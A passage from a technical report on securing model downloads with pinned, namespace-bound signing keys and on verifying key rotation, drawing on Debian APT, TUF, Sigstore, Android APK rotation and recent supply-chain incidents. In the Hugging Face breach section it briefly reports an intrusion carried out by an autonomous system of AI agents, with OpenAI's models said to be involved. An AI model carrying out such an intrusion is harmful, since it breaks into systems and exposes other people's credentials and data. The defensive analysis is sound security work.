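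Getting everyone to use the option was slow. Watson's *apt* (2019) is a reply in a thread where another developer had called the concept of one keyring for all sources wrong and proposed abandoning it. By July 2023, APT had begun showing a notice when an entry lacked the option (Debian, 2023, a mailing-list message). In a bug report, Debian's *apt* (2025), a user objected that even the official repositories now triggered the notice. An APT developer replied that the project was phasing out the default keyring and that APT could not guess which key belonged to which source. `apt-key` disappeared with Debian 13, according to Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt*. The current manual, in Arch Linux's *APT-SECURE(8)*, recommends embedding each key in its own repository's entry.

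Some APT maintainers doubted that this was worth the trouble. In *Migrating away from apt-key*, Klode (2021) called `signed-by` "security snakeoil" because Debian packages run installation scripts with full administrator rights, so a malicious package from any repository can rewrite the key settings. But in *modernize-sources warning still appearing on Questing*, Klode (2025) defended the warning about missing `signed-by` lines as security relevant.

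His earlier objection is correct for Debian packages but weaker for models, because weights in a format that stores only numbers don't run scripts when installed. It applies in full to pickle files and to models that come with their own code, so the process that loads models shouldn't have permission to edit the binding table.

Debian's binding is also too coarse for a model hub. An outside repository usually has one owner, so tying a key to the repository also ties it to the owner. A hub is one registry with a huge number of owners, so the table has to include the namespace as well. Even on Debian, `signed-by` doesn't control which packages a repository may supply. The Debian Wiki gives the example of a video-game emulator's repository, which shouldn't be able to replace the system's standard C library. Preventing that takes a second setting.

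### McCann's proposal for registries that sign

McCann wants to stop dependency confusion, an attack that exploits identical names at two registries. Suppose a company keeps a private package called `@acme/utils` on its own registry. An attacker publishes another `@acme/utils` on the public registry with a higher version number, and a build system that searches both may install the attacker's copy. In 2021 security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and over 30 other organisations. Companies defend themselves by configuring which registry to search, but a mistake there produces no error. The same confusion could arise between a public model hub and an internal registry if both use the company's name as a namespace.

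McCann's solution is to make each package carry proof of which registry supplied it.

1. Every registry has its own key pair. It publishes the public key at a fixed web address, with a list of the namespaces it is responsible for.
2. The publisher signs a manifest of the package before uploading it.
3. The registry checks this signature against the key it has registered for the publisher, recomputes the package's hash and confirms that the publisher may use the namespace. It then countersigns, which means signing a second statement that contains the manifest's hash, the registry's identity, the namespace, the version and the time.
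4. The consumer's configuration assigns each namespace to one registry and stores the fingerprint of that registry's key.
5. During installation, the consumer's program searches only that registry and checks both signatures. It rejects the package if the registry's key doesn't match the stored fingerprint.

The countersignature would catch a signed model that someone had copied to a different registry or namespace, which a publisher's signature alone can't do. However, the consumer pins only the registry's key and relies on the registry to identify the publisher's key. The pin check that McCann defines would not detect a stolen maintainer account, although McCann claims that key pinning protects against one. It covers only the registry's fingerprint, which stays the same when a thief takes over an account. To get that protection, the consumer would still need the publisher's key in a binding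 table.

The security argument rests on a threat model in which nobody can steal a publisher's or registry's key or break into the company's private registry. From this McCann derives a bound on the probability of a successful attack:

$$P(\text{attack}) \leq P(L_{\text{config}}) \cdot P(L_3)$$

Here $L_{\text{config}}$ is the event that an attacker changes the consumer's configuration, and $L_3$ is the event that the attacker has the registry's signing key. The threat model excludes key theft, so $P(L_3) = 0$ and the attack is impossible.

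The bound fails for the setup McCann describes, because the consumer's configuration file contains the pinned fingerprint and the threat model allows an attacker to change configuration. The attacker could replace the fingerprint with that of a malicious registry without stealing a key. McCann recommends moving fingerprints to a separate, protected file, which would prevent this, but he presents the move as a way to tighten the bound when the bound depends on it. His advice is sound for any binding table, because people often edit download settings and should rarely edit pins.

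McCann also compares eight package ecosystems (npm, Cargo, Hex.pm, PyPI, Go modules, Docker, NuGet and Maven) and finds that none has all four of the features he looks for: mandatory publisher signatures, a cryptographic identity for the registry, mandatory countersignatures and enforcement on the consumer's side. NuGet, for Microsoft's .NET packages, comes closest, but its countersignatures are optional and its installer doesn't check them by default. The comparison includes no model hub, and two entries look wrong. McCann lists signing on Maven as optional, although Maven Central requires it, and lists npm as having no registry identity, although npm signs packages with its own key. Correcting both entries wouldn't change the main finding, since npm doesn't make publishers sign and Maven has no registry signature.

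The evaluation measured speed and file size. On an Apple M-series processor, the median time to verify a package was between one and two milliseconds. The packages whose sizes McCann gives contained between 203 bytes and 2.4 kilobytes of source, so these times don't apply to a 100-gigabyte model, where hashing takes most of the time. McCann didn't test any attacks, and he based his table of resisted attacks on reasoning about the design. The system has no way to revoke a stolen publisher key. McCann is the sole author and works for Mashin, whose product is the case study. The proposal is useful as a design, but it gives little evidence about how such pins would perform in practice.

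### Which compromises a bound key pin stops

The results below assume that the company recorded the correct key before the attack, tied it to one namespace at one registry, and rejects unsigned models.

| Compromise | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen upload account | Replace files in one namespace | Blocked, if the signing key is kept elsewhere |
| Taken-over namespace | Publish under an abandoned name | Blocked for existing consumers |
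| Breached registry | Replace files in any namespace | Altered models blocked; old signed versions still pass |
| Stolen signing key | Sign as one publisher | Limited to the namespaces where the key counts |
| Hijacked build pipeline | Make the publisher's own system sign a malicious release | Missed |
| Poisoned training | Change the model before anyone signs it | Missed |

Attacks through a stolen upload account are the easiest for pinning to stop. In 2021 an attacker broke into the account of the maintainer of `ua-parser-js`, a JavaScript package with over 7 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions. If the maintainer had always signed releases with a key kept somewhere else, consumers who pinned that key would have rejected the malicious versions. Pinning doesn't help if the publisher stores the signing key with the access token, or if the same login can be used to upload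 a model and to get a keyless signature for it.

### Taken-over namespaces

An attacker may not need to steal an account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name again. The consequences depend on whether the organisation moved its models first.

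If the organisation deleted all its models before closing its account, downloads fail until somebody takes the name, so users have some chance of noticing. If it first transferred its models to another organisation, as it might after an acquisition, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Users' programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. An attacker can then register the old name and upload a model at the old address. The attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and programs that use the old address start downloading it without interruption.

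Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models. Several of the models came from organisations that no longer existed. They registered one of these organisations' names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that gives an outsider remote control of the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects whose code contained names that could be re-registered. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

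A pin on the old owner's key blocks the attack in both cases, because registering a name doesn't give the attacker the key. A company that first downloads from the namespace after the takeover isn't protected, because it would record the attacker's key under trust on first use. Keyless pins may fail if the publisher's email domain lapses as well, because whoever buys the domain might be able to obtain certificates for the old signing address.

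A legitimate transfer can also trigger an alarm later, because the new owner will probably sign the next version with a different key. Existing files keep their old signatures and still pass. It makes sense for the pipeline to report a redirect as soon as it finds one, so that the company can check the transfer, add a row for the new namespace and stop using the old address before somebody else claims it.

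### The Hugging Face breach

A registry breach is more serious because the intruder may be able to write to every namespace. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system and ran code on one of its machines, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

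Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It went further for its own container images and published packages, saying it had verified that they were clean. The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models. A later account, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, and no database write from the machines it examined. It also warns that these findings are limited, because the attacker could have had write access even if no bad package shipped. Neither account proves that the hosted models were unaltered.

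A company that had recorded digests before the intrusion could have checked those versions itself by downloading them again and comparing the digests. To check a version released during the intrusion, it would have needed a pinned signing key from the publisher. Few publishers sign their models, so most consumers had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation.

A key pin protects against a registry breach only if the intruder can't reach the signing keys. In this case the attacker obtained credentials that Hugging Face's services used, so if the registry had stored publishers' signing keys, the attacker might have obtained those too.

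### Stolen keys and hijacked pipelines

A thief who has the publisher's signing key still passes the pin check, and binding the key to one registry only limits where it works. In the example with 12 namespaces, a stolen hub key works in one instead of all 12. The thief also has to get the files to the consumer, for instance through a stolen upload account, so it helps if the publisher stores the signing key separately from the upload credentials. But the stolen key still works in the namespace the publisher's customers use, and for a popular publisher that may account for most of the damage.

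An attacker who hijacks a build pipeline can achieve the same result without stealing a long-lived key. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes. The packages belonged to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's postmortem. The attacker exploited workflows that ran with excessive privileges when outsiders proposed changes, planted files in a store that other build jobs reuse (cache poisoning), and extracted a token from a running job.

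GDS K S (2026) reports in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the attacker didn't steal any maintainer's npm credentials and that the packages carried valid SLSA provenance, a signed record of the source repository and build system that produced a package. The record was accurate because TanStack's own pipeline had built the malicious packages. A consumer who had pinned that repository and workflow would have accepted them.

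TanStack was one victim of a larger campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) cites the security company Socket, which dates the campaign from 29 April and suspects a group called TeamPCP. NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026) describes a worm that had spread to at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI by 12 May, although the counts varied between trackers and were still changing. The affected packages included `guardrails-ai`, a library for checking language model output, and several from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which was affected through TanStack, reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the incident had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

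A binding table would probably have done little to slow the worm. The worm published malicious versions of each victim's packages under the victim's own name, so it didn't need to use one project's key in another project's namespace. It attacked software packages, but a model publisher that signs from an automated workflow is exposed to the same method. Digest pins give some protection, because a company that stays on a recorded version doesn't install the malicious one. A company that upgrades automatically could install a bad release within minutes, but waiting a few days may give it time to hear about the attack.

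Insiders can also misuse a signing process. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in `xz-utils`, a widely used compression library, planted by an attacker who had spent years winning the maintainer's trust. He says cryptographic checks can't catch this kind of social engineering, and key pinning can't either.

A pin also can't detect poisoned training data, since the publisher signs any resulting backdoor along with the rest of the weights. If someone discovers the backdoor later, a company that kept the signatures and digests of the models it admitted can work out which of its machines are running the affected version.

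## How can a publisher prove that a new key is its own?

A binding table rejects a publisher's legitimate replacement key as well as an intruder's key, and a signature from the new key doesn't help the consumer tell them apart. To prove that the new key is its own, the publisher needs to use something the consumer trusted before the change, such as the old key, a second key or a phone number in a contract. Which of these the consumer can still trust depends on what happened to the old key.

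### Safe, lost and stolen keys

If the old key is safe, only the publisher can use it, so anything signed with it still comes from the publisher. If the publisher has lost the key, for instance because a hardware token broke, nobody can sign with it. If somebody has copied the key, both the thief and the publisher can sign, and consumers can't tell their signatures apart.

| Evidence for the new key | Old key safe | Old key lost | Old key stolen |
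|---|---|---|---|
| Statement signed with the old key | Works | Publisher can't make one | Proves nothing, since the thief can make one too |
| Backup key that consumers recorded earlier | Works | Works | Works, unless the thief has the backup as well |
| Separate root keys with a threshold | Works | Works | Works, unless the thief has enough root keys |
| Confirmation over a second channel | Works | Works | Works, unless the attacker controls the channel |
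| Entry in a public log | Shows that the change happened | Shows that the change happened | May expose the thief, if somebody is watching |

A consumer rarely knows which column applies, because a thief introducing a new key will describe it as a routine replacement. The publisher may not know either. If an employee leaves a laptop containing the key in a taxi, the publisher has lost the key and someone else may have found it. It is safest to treat a missing key as stolen unless the publisher knows it was destroyed.

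### Cross-signing

In cross-signing, the publisher signs the new key with the old one. It writes a statement $s$ that contains the new public key and computes $c = \text{Sign}(sk_{\text{old}}, s)$. The consumer runs $\text{Verify}(pk_{\text{old}}, s, c)$, where $pk_{\text{old}}$ is the key it has already pinned. If the check passes, a holder of the old key chose the new one, and the consumer doesn't have to trust the registry that delivered the statement.

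The statement should specify the registry and namespace. Otherwise somebody could reuse a cross-signature meant for an internal registry to justify a new key on a public hub. The publisher should also sign the statement with the new key, which shows that somebody holds its private half and catches the mistake of pasting in the wrong public key.

An attacker can also reuse an old statement. Suppose a publisher moves from key A to key B, and later replaces B with C because an attacker has copied B. A consumer who missed both changes still pins A. The attacker can send that consumer the genuine statement, signed with A, that names B as the new key, and the consumer will pin a key the attacker holds. Serial numbers on the statements help if the consumer can learn the latest number from a source the attacker doesn't control.

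A cross-signature made after the old key is stolen doesn't prove that the new key is the publisher's, because the thief can use the old key to sign a key of their own, and the consumer's check will pass. A date in the statement doesn't help, because the thief can write any date. If the consumer's software follows cross-signatures automatically, the damage lasts longer, because the software moves the pin to a key that only the thief holds and then rejects the publisher's real releases. A cross-signature from before the theft is still good evidence, but the consumer needs proof of its age, such as their own saved copy or a timestamp from an independent service.

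### Android's chain of certificates

Android has used a form of cross-signing since 2018. An Android app comes as an APK, a package file that the developer signs. Once a phone has installed an app, it accepts updates only from the same signer, so the phone in effect pins the developer's key on first use. Android 9 added a way to change that key, which Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3* calls proof of rotation. For a developer who has moved from key A to B and then to C, it works like this:

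1. At the first change, the developer gives a signing tool both A and B. The tool creates a list that starts with A's certificate, followed by B's certificate, which A signs. Android Developers' *apksigner* documents the command.
2. At the next change, the tool adds C's certificate, which B signs.
3. The developer signs the app update with C and includes the list in the part of the package that C's signature covers.
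4. The phone checks C's signature on the package, checks each link in the list, and confirms that C comes last.
5. The phone looks for the key it already trusts. If that is A, it finds A in the list and installs the update, even if it never received a version signed with B.

The developer can also set flags beside each certificate to restrict what an old key may do. Keyfactor's *APK Lineage Signer*, the manual for a commercial signing product, documents settings for these rights. The rollback right is the most relevant to a model publisher. Cashman (2018) introduced it in *Add ROLLBACK past signing cert capability* so that an app could return to an earlier certificate. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*, this right "defeats the purpose of rotation", because anyone with the old key can sign an update that undoes the change. Debian's copy of the tool's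 manual explains that developers can withdraw an old certificate's rights once their users have moved to the new one.

Withdrawing the rights only protects phones that have installed an update signed with the new key. A phone that still has the last version signed with A will accept another update signed with A, even one from a thief. Similarly, a model consumer is still exposed to whoever has the old key if it approves the new key but leaves the old one in its binding table, or if it never hears about the change.

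Older versions of Android limit the scheme further. Under version 3.1, phones with Android 13 or later check the new key, while older phones ignore it and check the original. A developer who supports both has to keep signing with the original key, even if they changed keys because somebody stole it. The Android Open Source Project advises against key rotation on Android 12 and earlier. Some problems arose because other parts of Android compared keys without fully accounting for the list. For example, before a fix in Android 12, two apps could lose a shared permission if each had moved to a different new key.

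Version 3 of the scheme allows only one signer at each step, so anyone who steals the current key can extend the list, and losing that key leaves the developer unable to extend it. Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2*, introduced with Android 17, pairs an ordinary key with one designed to resist quantum computers. Both keys must approve any later change, so a thief would need both. But losing either one would block the next change unless the developer has kept a fallback.

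### How The Update Framework divides up the keys

Requiring two signatures out of two protects against theft but makes losing a key more serious. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, lets a publisher balance the two risks by setting a threshold, the number of signatures required, such as any three out of five. Work on TUF began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

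TUF also divides signing among four main roles. Each role has its own keys and threshold, and signs a small metadata file.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of every role, including root | Offline | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that consumers may download | Offline | Approve a malicious file, with help from the snapshot and timestamp keys |
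| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline | Hide new releases, with help from the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, renewed often | Online | Hide new releases until the snapshot expires |

The consumer's program starts with the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot gives the version of the targets file, and the targets file gives the hash of the download. At each step, the program checks that the metadata has enough signatures from the right keys, that it hasn't expired, and that its version number is no lower than the last one the program received.

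A model publisher could use the targets role to list its models, or to delegate everything under `vision/` to one team's signing key. The delegation restricts the team's key to those file names, much as a binding table restricts a key to a namespace. To replace the team's key, the publisher uses the targets role to sign a new delegation that lists a different key. This doesn't require the old key, so it works even if that key is lost or stolen.

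TUF therefore solves the problem that defeats cross-signing, as long as the keys above the stolen one are safe. Consumers pin the root keys, which the publisher uses to authorize its other keys. The publisher rarely needs the root keys, so it can keep them offline, for instance on hardware tokens in different buildings.

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide a key change. An attacker who controls the registry can't forge new metadata without the right keys, but can continue serving the old files, so consumers keep trusting a key the publisher has withdrawn. For a team's signing key, this works only until the timestamp file expires, which might be within a day. A change of root keys can stay hidden until the consumer's copy of the root file expires. A row in a binding table has no expiry date unless the company adds one.

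### The rule for replacing root keys

Consumers need some way to learn about new root keys, since even a well-protected token can break. TUF numbers each version of the root file, and a consumer who has version $N$ updates as follows:

1. The program requests version $N+1$ by its number.
2. It checks that enough keys from version $N$ have signed the new file, and that enough keys from version $N+1$ have signed it too. Each key counts only once towards each threshold.
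3. It checks that the version number is exactly $N+1$ and saves the file.
4. It repeats these steps until the registry has no newer version, and then checks that the last one hasn't expired.

Let $K_N$ be the set of root keys in version $N$, $t_N$ the threshold, and $S$ the set of keys with valid signatures on the new file. The program accepts version $N+1$ only if

$$|S \cap K_N| \ge t_N \quad \text{and} \quad |S \cap K_{N+1}| \ge t_{N+1}.$$

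The left-hand condition is a cross-signature with a threshold. The right-hand condition shows that the new keyholders can sign. Without it, a publisher could mistakenly switch to keys that nobody holds and then be unable to approve version $N+2$. Because the program checks every version in order, a consumer who has been offline for years can still follow the chain.

Suppose the publisher has root keys A, B, C, D and E with a threshold of three, and the token that holds E breaks. The publisher writes a new root file with A, B, C, D and a new key F, and A, B and C sign it. All three keys appear in both versions, so $|S \cap K_N| = 3$ and $|S \cap K_{N+1}| = 3$, and consumers accept the file without manual work. The rule doesn't require F to sign, but it would be sensible to have F sign too, to confirm that it works. If E turns out to have been stolen, the thief had only one of the three signatures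 needed, and E stops counting as soon as a consumer updates.

Suppose a thief copies A, B and C. The thief writes a version $N+1$ that lists three keys of their own, X, Y and Z, with a threshold of three, and signs it with all six keys, which meets both conditions. The publisher still has A to E and can write a competing version $N+1$, so a consumer accepts whichever file arrives first. A consumer who accepts the thief's file will then require version $N+2$ to be signed by X, Y and Z, which the publisher can't do. The thief needs a way to deliver the file, such as control of the registry.

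TUF can't repair this itself. Its specification says the publisher should replace the root keys through a separate channel, and that it is safest to assume attackers have already installed malware on affected machines.

If a publisher has $n$ keys and a change needs approval from at least $t$ of them, the publisher can lose up to $n-t$ keys and still approve a change, while a thief would have to copy at least $t$ keys to approve a change.

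| Rule | Keys the publisher can lose | Keys a thief can copy without gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

A stolen hardware token counts once in each column, because the publisher has lost the key and the thief has gained it. The figures also hold only if keys are lost or stolen independently of each other, so five tokens in the same safe give little more protection against a burglar than one.

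### How Sigstore replaces its own root

Sigstore distributes the keys of its certificate authority, Fulcio, and its log, Rekor, under a TUF root, so anyone who pins a keyless identity depends on this root. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced the ceremony that created it in June 2021. Five people from Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University were to create keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. All five would sign the first root file, and later changes would need a majority.

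Sigstore also asked viewers to publish the file's hash as widely as possible, such as on Twitter or blockchains. TUF leaves open how a new user gets a genuine first copy of the file, and spreading the hash helped with this problem. An attacker might replace the hash on one website, but replacing hundreds of copies held by strangers would be much harder.

Sigstore originally planned to publish an updated root every four months and to replace keyholders after about 18 months on average. It has since changed its procedure and moved to a tool called tuf-on-ci (Kukkonen, 2024, *Rewriting Root Signing*). Its signing instructions list five keyholders and a default threshold of three for both root and targets.

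A correctly signed key change can still interrupt consumers if their software can't read it. When Sigstore made one change to its root, it said that compatible programs would fetch the new metadata automatically, but that users of version 1 of Cosign had to upgrade. The Rust version of Sigstore's software also had a problem, because the TUF library it used didn't support the latest specification.

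Companies that copy Sigstore's keys or addresses into their own scripts have to update them by hand. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warned that the project would shut down its 2025 log server after launching a 2026 one, and advised against writing the server's address into pipelines that are hard to change. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes a trust file that lets keys change without a new version of the program.

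A company with a private Sigstore instance has to deliver such files itself. Petrov (2026) chose TUF for this because copying the files to every environment by hand would be inconvenient, especially when keys or service addresses changed. TUF also needs upkeep because its root expires. If nobody renews the root in time, consumers' update checks fail even if there is no attack. One user who had followed a tutorial for a private TUF root later asked Sigstore what to do when it expired.

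### Backup keys announced in advance

A small publisher that doesn't want to run TUF can get some of the same protection by creating its next key early, storing it offline and announcing its fingerprint while the current key is still safe. Consumers record the fingerprint as that of the expected successor. If the publisher later loses the current key, it signs with the next one, and consumers check that key against the recorded fingerprint. If a thief takes the current key and offers a different successor, the fingerprint won't match.

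The publisher's announcement of its backup key has to reach consumers before the current key is stolen. A company that starts using the publisher's models after the theft could receive the thief's announcement instead, with a valid signature from the current key. The thief may also tell existing consumers that the publisher has chosen a different backup. Consumers should therefore change a recorded backup only if both the current key and the recorded backup have signed the change. If the publisher has lost the backup, it has to confirm the change in another way.

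If consumers add the backup key to the approved set $P(r, n)$ straight away, a thief who steals either key can attack them. It is safer to store the backup separately and approve it only when the publisher announces the switch.

Android's version 3.2 scheme uses a fallback key in a similar way. Google advises developers to let the old key keep its rollback right while they move to the new pair of keys, so that they can go back if something fails. It recommends withdrawing that right once the new keys work reliably. Until then, a thief who has the old key could also roll back to it.

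### Second channels and public logs

If an attacker has the only key a consumer knows about, a signature from that key can't prove that a new key belongs to the publisher. The publisher has to confirm the new key's fingerprint through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to a number in a support contract. A notice on the model's registry page isn't enough, because an attacker who can replace the model can probably edit the page too. The publisher's website is better, unless the same stolen login gives access to both.

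A transparency log can expose a thief who signs under a stolen identity, but only if somebody checks it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* tells users to monitor the log for their own identities and to check that its history is consistent. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* says that Purdue University runs a monitor to check that nobody has removed or rewritten entries. That would catch a dishonest log operator but not a thief who signs as `releases@example-lab.com`, because the log would correctly record a signing that took place. Only somebody who knows which releases Example Lab made can spot the false one. Sigstore provides a tool that monitors the log for a chosen identity, but the publisher has to set it up and respond to its alerts.

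Even then, the false entry stays in the log, because Rekor has no way to remove it (Kjell, 2025). Kjell adds that most people would rather recover a compromised identity than abandon it. Consumers therefore need a separate, trusted way to learn which logged signatures to reject, and he proposes remedies that use TUF and in-toto.

Logs are less useful for bare keys. An intruder who signs a model with a new key pair doesn't have to log anything, and a consumer who verifies with only a public key won't notice that an entry is missing. A log would reveal substituted bare keys only if publishers logged every key change and consumers rejected any change that wasn't logged.

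### What model consumers have to do by hand

The usual procedures for verifying signatures with the OMS tools, on NVIDIA's NGC and on Hugging Face don't check for a statement linking a new key to an old one. A publisher may still issue one separately, so consumers should ask before assuming that none exists.

If consumers have pinned the publisher's own certificate authority, the authority works much like a TUF root with a single key. If that key is lost or stolen, consumers have to replace the authority's certificate by hand. They also need a way to learn which of its older certificates to reject.

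For bare keys, a publisher and a consumer can carry out the change with tools they already have:

1. The publisher writes a short file with the old and new fingerprints, the registry, the namespace, a serial number and the date.
2. It signs the file with both keys. OMS should work for this, because it can hash files of any format.
3. The consumer checks the old key's signature with its own saved copy of that key, and then checks the new key's signature.
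4. The consumer contacts the publisher through a second channel, confirms the new fingerprint, and asks why the key is changing and whether anyone else may have had access to the old one.
5. If the answers are satisfactory, the consumer adds the new fingerprint to the binding table and removes the old one. Digest pins let it keep using versions it has already checked.

A publisher that has lost its old key can't provide the old signature in the second step. Unless the consumer recorded a backup key, the decision then depends entirely on the second channel. An attacker who never had the old key would also claim to have lost it, so the consumer should ask for stronger confirmation than it would for a cross-signed change.

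## Who should approve a new key, and what should they check?

Someone who isn't waiting for the model should make the final decision on a new key. When a pipeline rejects an unfamiliar key, the team that asked for the model usually wants it running that day. If someone on that team can edit the binding table, the quickest way to clear the alert is to paste in the new fingerprint, which removes the pin's protection. The company therefore also needs a way to keep the existing model running while somebody checks the new key.

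### The procedure and its owners

| Step | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Import job | Reject the unknown key and open a ticket with the registry, namespace and both fingerprints |
| 2. Quarantine | Import job | Move the new version to storage that production servers can't read |
| 3. Keep serving | Platform team | Run the approved version from its digest pin and pause upgrades for that namespace |
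| 4. Classify | Security investigator | Work out whether the change is planned, an emergency or unexplained |
| 5. Gather evidence | Security investigator | Confirm the new fingerprint with the publisher through an independent channel |
| 6. Decide | Approver outside the requesting team | Repeat at least one check, then approve or reject |
| 7. Record | Approver | Save the decision, the reasons and the evidence |
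| 8. Update the pin | Platform team | Add the new key and run the import again from quarantine |
| 9. End the old key | Platform team | Set its last date and test that the import job then refuses it |

The requester can explain how urgent the model is and pass on contacts at the publisher, but shouldn't approve the key alone. A requester with a deadline has a reason to accept a weak explanation for the new key. Requiring a separate approver also means that an attacker needs two stolen logins, rather than one, to request a malicious model and approve the key that signed it.

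The approver should check a source directly instead of only reading the investigator's summary, because a forged notice that fooled the investigator would otherwise fool the approver too. For example, the approver can look up the publisher's phone number in the contract and check that the investigator called that number. A company with only two engineers can still do this if one investigates and the other approves.

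The company can enforce this by keeping the binding table in a version-controlled repository that rejects changes a second person hasn't reviewed, and by giving the import job read-only access.

Any engineer on call should be able to suspend a key alone, without the approval needed to add one, because a mistaken suspension only delays new versions, while waiting to suspend a stolen key could let a malicious model in. An attacker could falsely report a theft to hold back a security fix, so the investigator still has to follow up each suspension promptly.

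### Classifying the change

The alert looks the same for several kinds of change, and some changes don't cause an alert at all.

A publisher may keep its key and only extend the expiry date. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-03* (2026) announced that the GPG key with the fingerprint `C874…`, due to expire in April 2026, would last until March 2030. A pin on the fingerprint still matches, so the consumer only has to confirm the new date and update the record. HashiCorp expected users to have nothing to do, but its status page also reported errors in Terraform, its program for setting up cloud systems, and a related installer after what it called a rotation of this key, so even a change of date is worth testing before the old date passes.

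GPG also lets a publisher sign with subkeys, which a longer-lived primary key certifies. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2022-11* (2022) describes a switch to a new signing subkey under the same primary key. A consumer who had pinned the primary key's fingerprint would have seen no change, just as a consumer who pins a certificate authority sees no change when the authority certifies a new key.

In a planned rotation, the publisher replaces the whole key and gives notice. Datadog, a monitoring company, published the old and new key fingerprints for its Linux packages. It planned to switch keys in June 2024 and retire the old ones that September. An emergency rotation follows the theft of a key, or a leak that might have led to theft. If nobody can explain the change, the company that pinned the old key should treat the new version as hostile and leave it in quarantine.

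The age of the old key helps classify the change. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests using a private signing key for at most about one to three years, a period it calls the key's cryptoperiod. A replacement after two years fits that range, but one after two months needs an explanation. The range is rough, and it reflects the chance of somebody gaining access to the key more than the chance of somebody breaking the mathematics.

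An attacker can read the same guidance and wait for a plausible date to introduce a new key. When the publisher labels a key change "planned", the investigator should therefore check for notice that arrived before the new key.

### Evidence from outside the registry

A notice on the publisher's registry page is weak evidence because an attacker who can replace the model can usually edit the page too.

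Suppose an honest publisher posts a notice in 90% of key changes, and an attacker who controls the page does so in 90% of attacks. Because the notice is equally likely either way, seeing it shouldn't change the company's estimate of whether the key change is an attack. A missing notice shouldn't change the estimate either, though the investigator can ask about it.

The evidence for a key may not be separate from the download, even when the publisher runs its own site. HashiCorp's *Linux Package Indexes* tells users to download a key and compare it with a fingerprint on the page, which is served by one of the hosts that serve the packages. The comparison catches a damaged or mixed-up key file but doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the host. A certificate downloaded from NGC along with the model has the same weakness.

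| Channel | What an attacker would also have to control |
|---|---|
| Notice on the registry page | Nothing beyond the registry or the upload account |
| Email from the publisher | An email account, or a convincing lookalike address |
| Security page on the publisher's own website | The website, which may share a login with the registry |
| Call to a number saved in the contract | The phone line, or somebody at the publisher |
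| Meeting with a known employee | That employee, or a convincing impersonation |
| Announcement the company archived months ago | The company's own archive |

The company should collect a publisher's contact details when it first approves the publisher, because a phone number in a later key-change notice may belong to an attacker. When the key changes, the investigator should call the publisher using the saved details, ask an employee to read out the new fingerprint, and compare every character. If the investigator reads it out instead, a busy employee may just say yes.

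The investigator can also send the publisher random text and ask them to sign it with the new key. Barker and Barker call this proof of possession, and certificate authorities use it before they certify a key. Since the text is new, nobody can answer with an old signature. If the new key is an attacker's, the attacker could sign the text too, so the test is useful only if the request goes to a contact the company already trusts.

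For keys that protect a lot, the draft also describes slower methods, such as delivering the key in person or by bonded courier. A large customer could ask to receive the fingerprint at a meeting or by registered letter.

Evidence about a key sometimes conflicts even when no attacker is involved. During one rotation of its Linux package key, HashiCorp warned that the fingerprint on its site was outdated and might not match the active key, so a careful customer could have found a mismatch. The approver should still keep the version in quarantine until the publisher corrects the fingerprint, because explaining away one mismatch makes it easier to explain away the next.

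### A planned rotation from alert to closure

Suppose a company pins the key fingerprint `4f1c…` for `example-lab/` on a public hub. On 4 May 2026, Example Lab emails its customers a new fingerprint, `c83d…`. The lab will sign version 5 with the new key from 1 June, and sign fixes for version 4 with the old key until 30 June. The company's data science team receives the email but doesn't forward it.

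On 2 June the import job finds version 5, rejects its key and quarantines the files. The platform team leaves version 4 running from its digest pin. An investigator finds the notice in the mail archive, dated four weeks before the alert. The notice is signed with both the old and new keys, and the old key's signature verifies against the company's saved copy of that key. This cross-signature is good evidence unless someone has stolen the old key, so the investigator calls the number in the support contract. Example Lab's release manager reads out `c83d…` in full, says the old key is safe and signs a random text with the new one.

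On 4 June an approver from the security team checks the phone number and repeats the signature check on the notice. The platform team then changes the pin record.

| Field | Before | After: old key | After: new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Public hub | Public hub | Public hub |
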